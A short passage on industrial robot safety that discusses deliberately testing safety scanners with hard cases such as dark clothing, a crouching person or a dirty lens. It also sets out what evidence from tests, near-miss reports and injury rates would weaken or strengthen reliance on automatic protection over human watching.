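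Engineers therefore need to test the scanner deliberately, for example with dark clothing, a crouching person or a dirty lens. Where applicable, the regulation requires makers to let users test safety functions. Such tests are more useful than asking the operator to watch for a failure she may see once a year. The case for relying on these functions would weaken if the tests often revealed faults that automatic checks had missed, or if near-miss reports showed people regularly stopping robots that the protection should have stopped. It would strengthen if injuries decreased on lines with better protection and did not rise when those lines reduced human monitoring.
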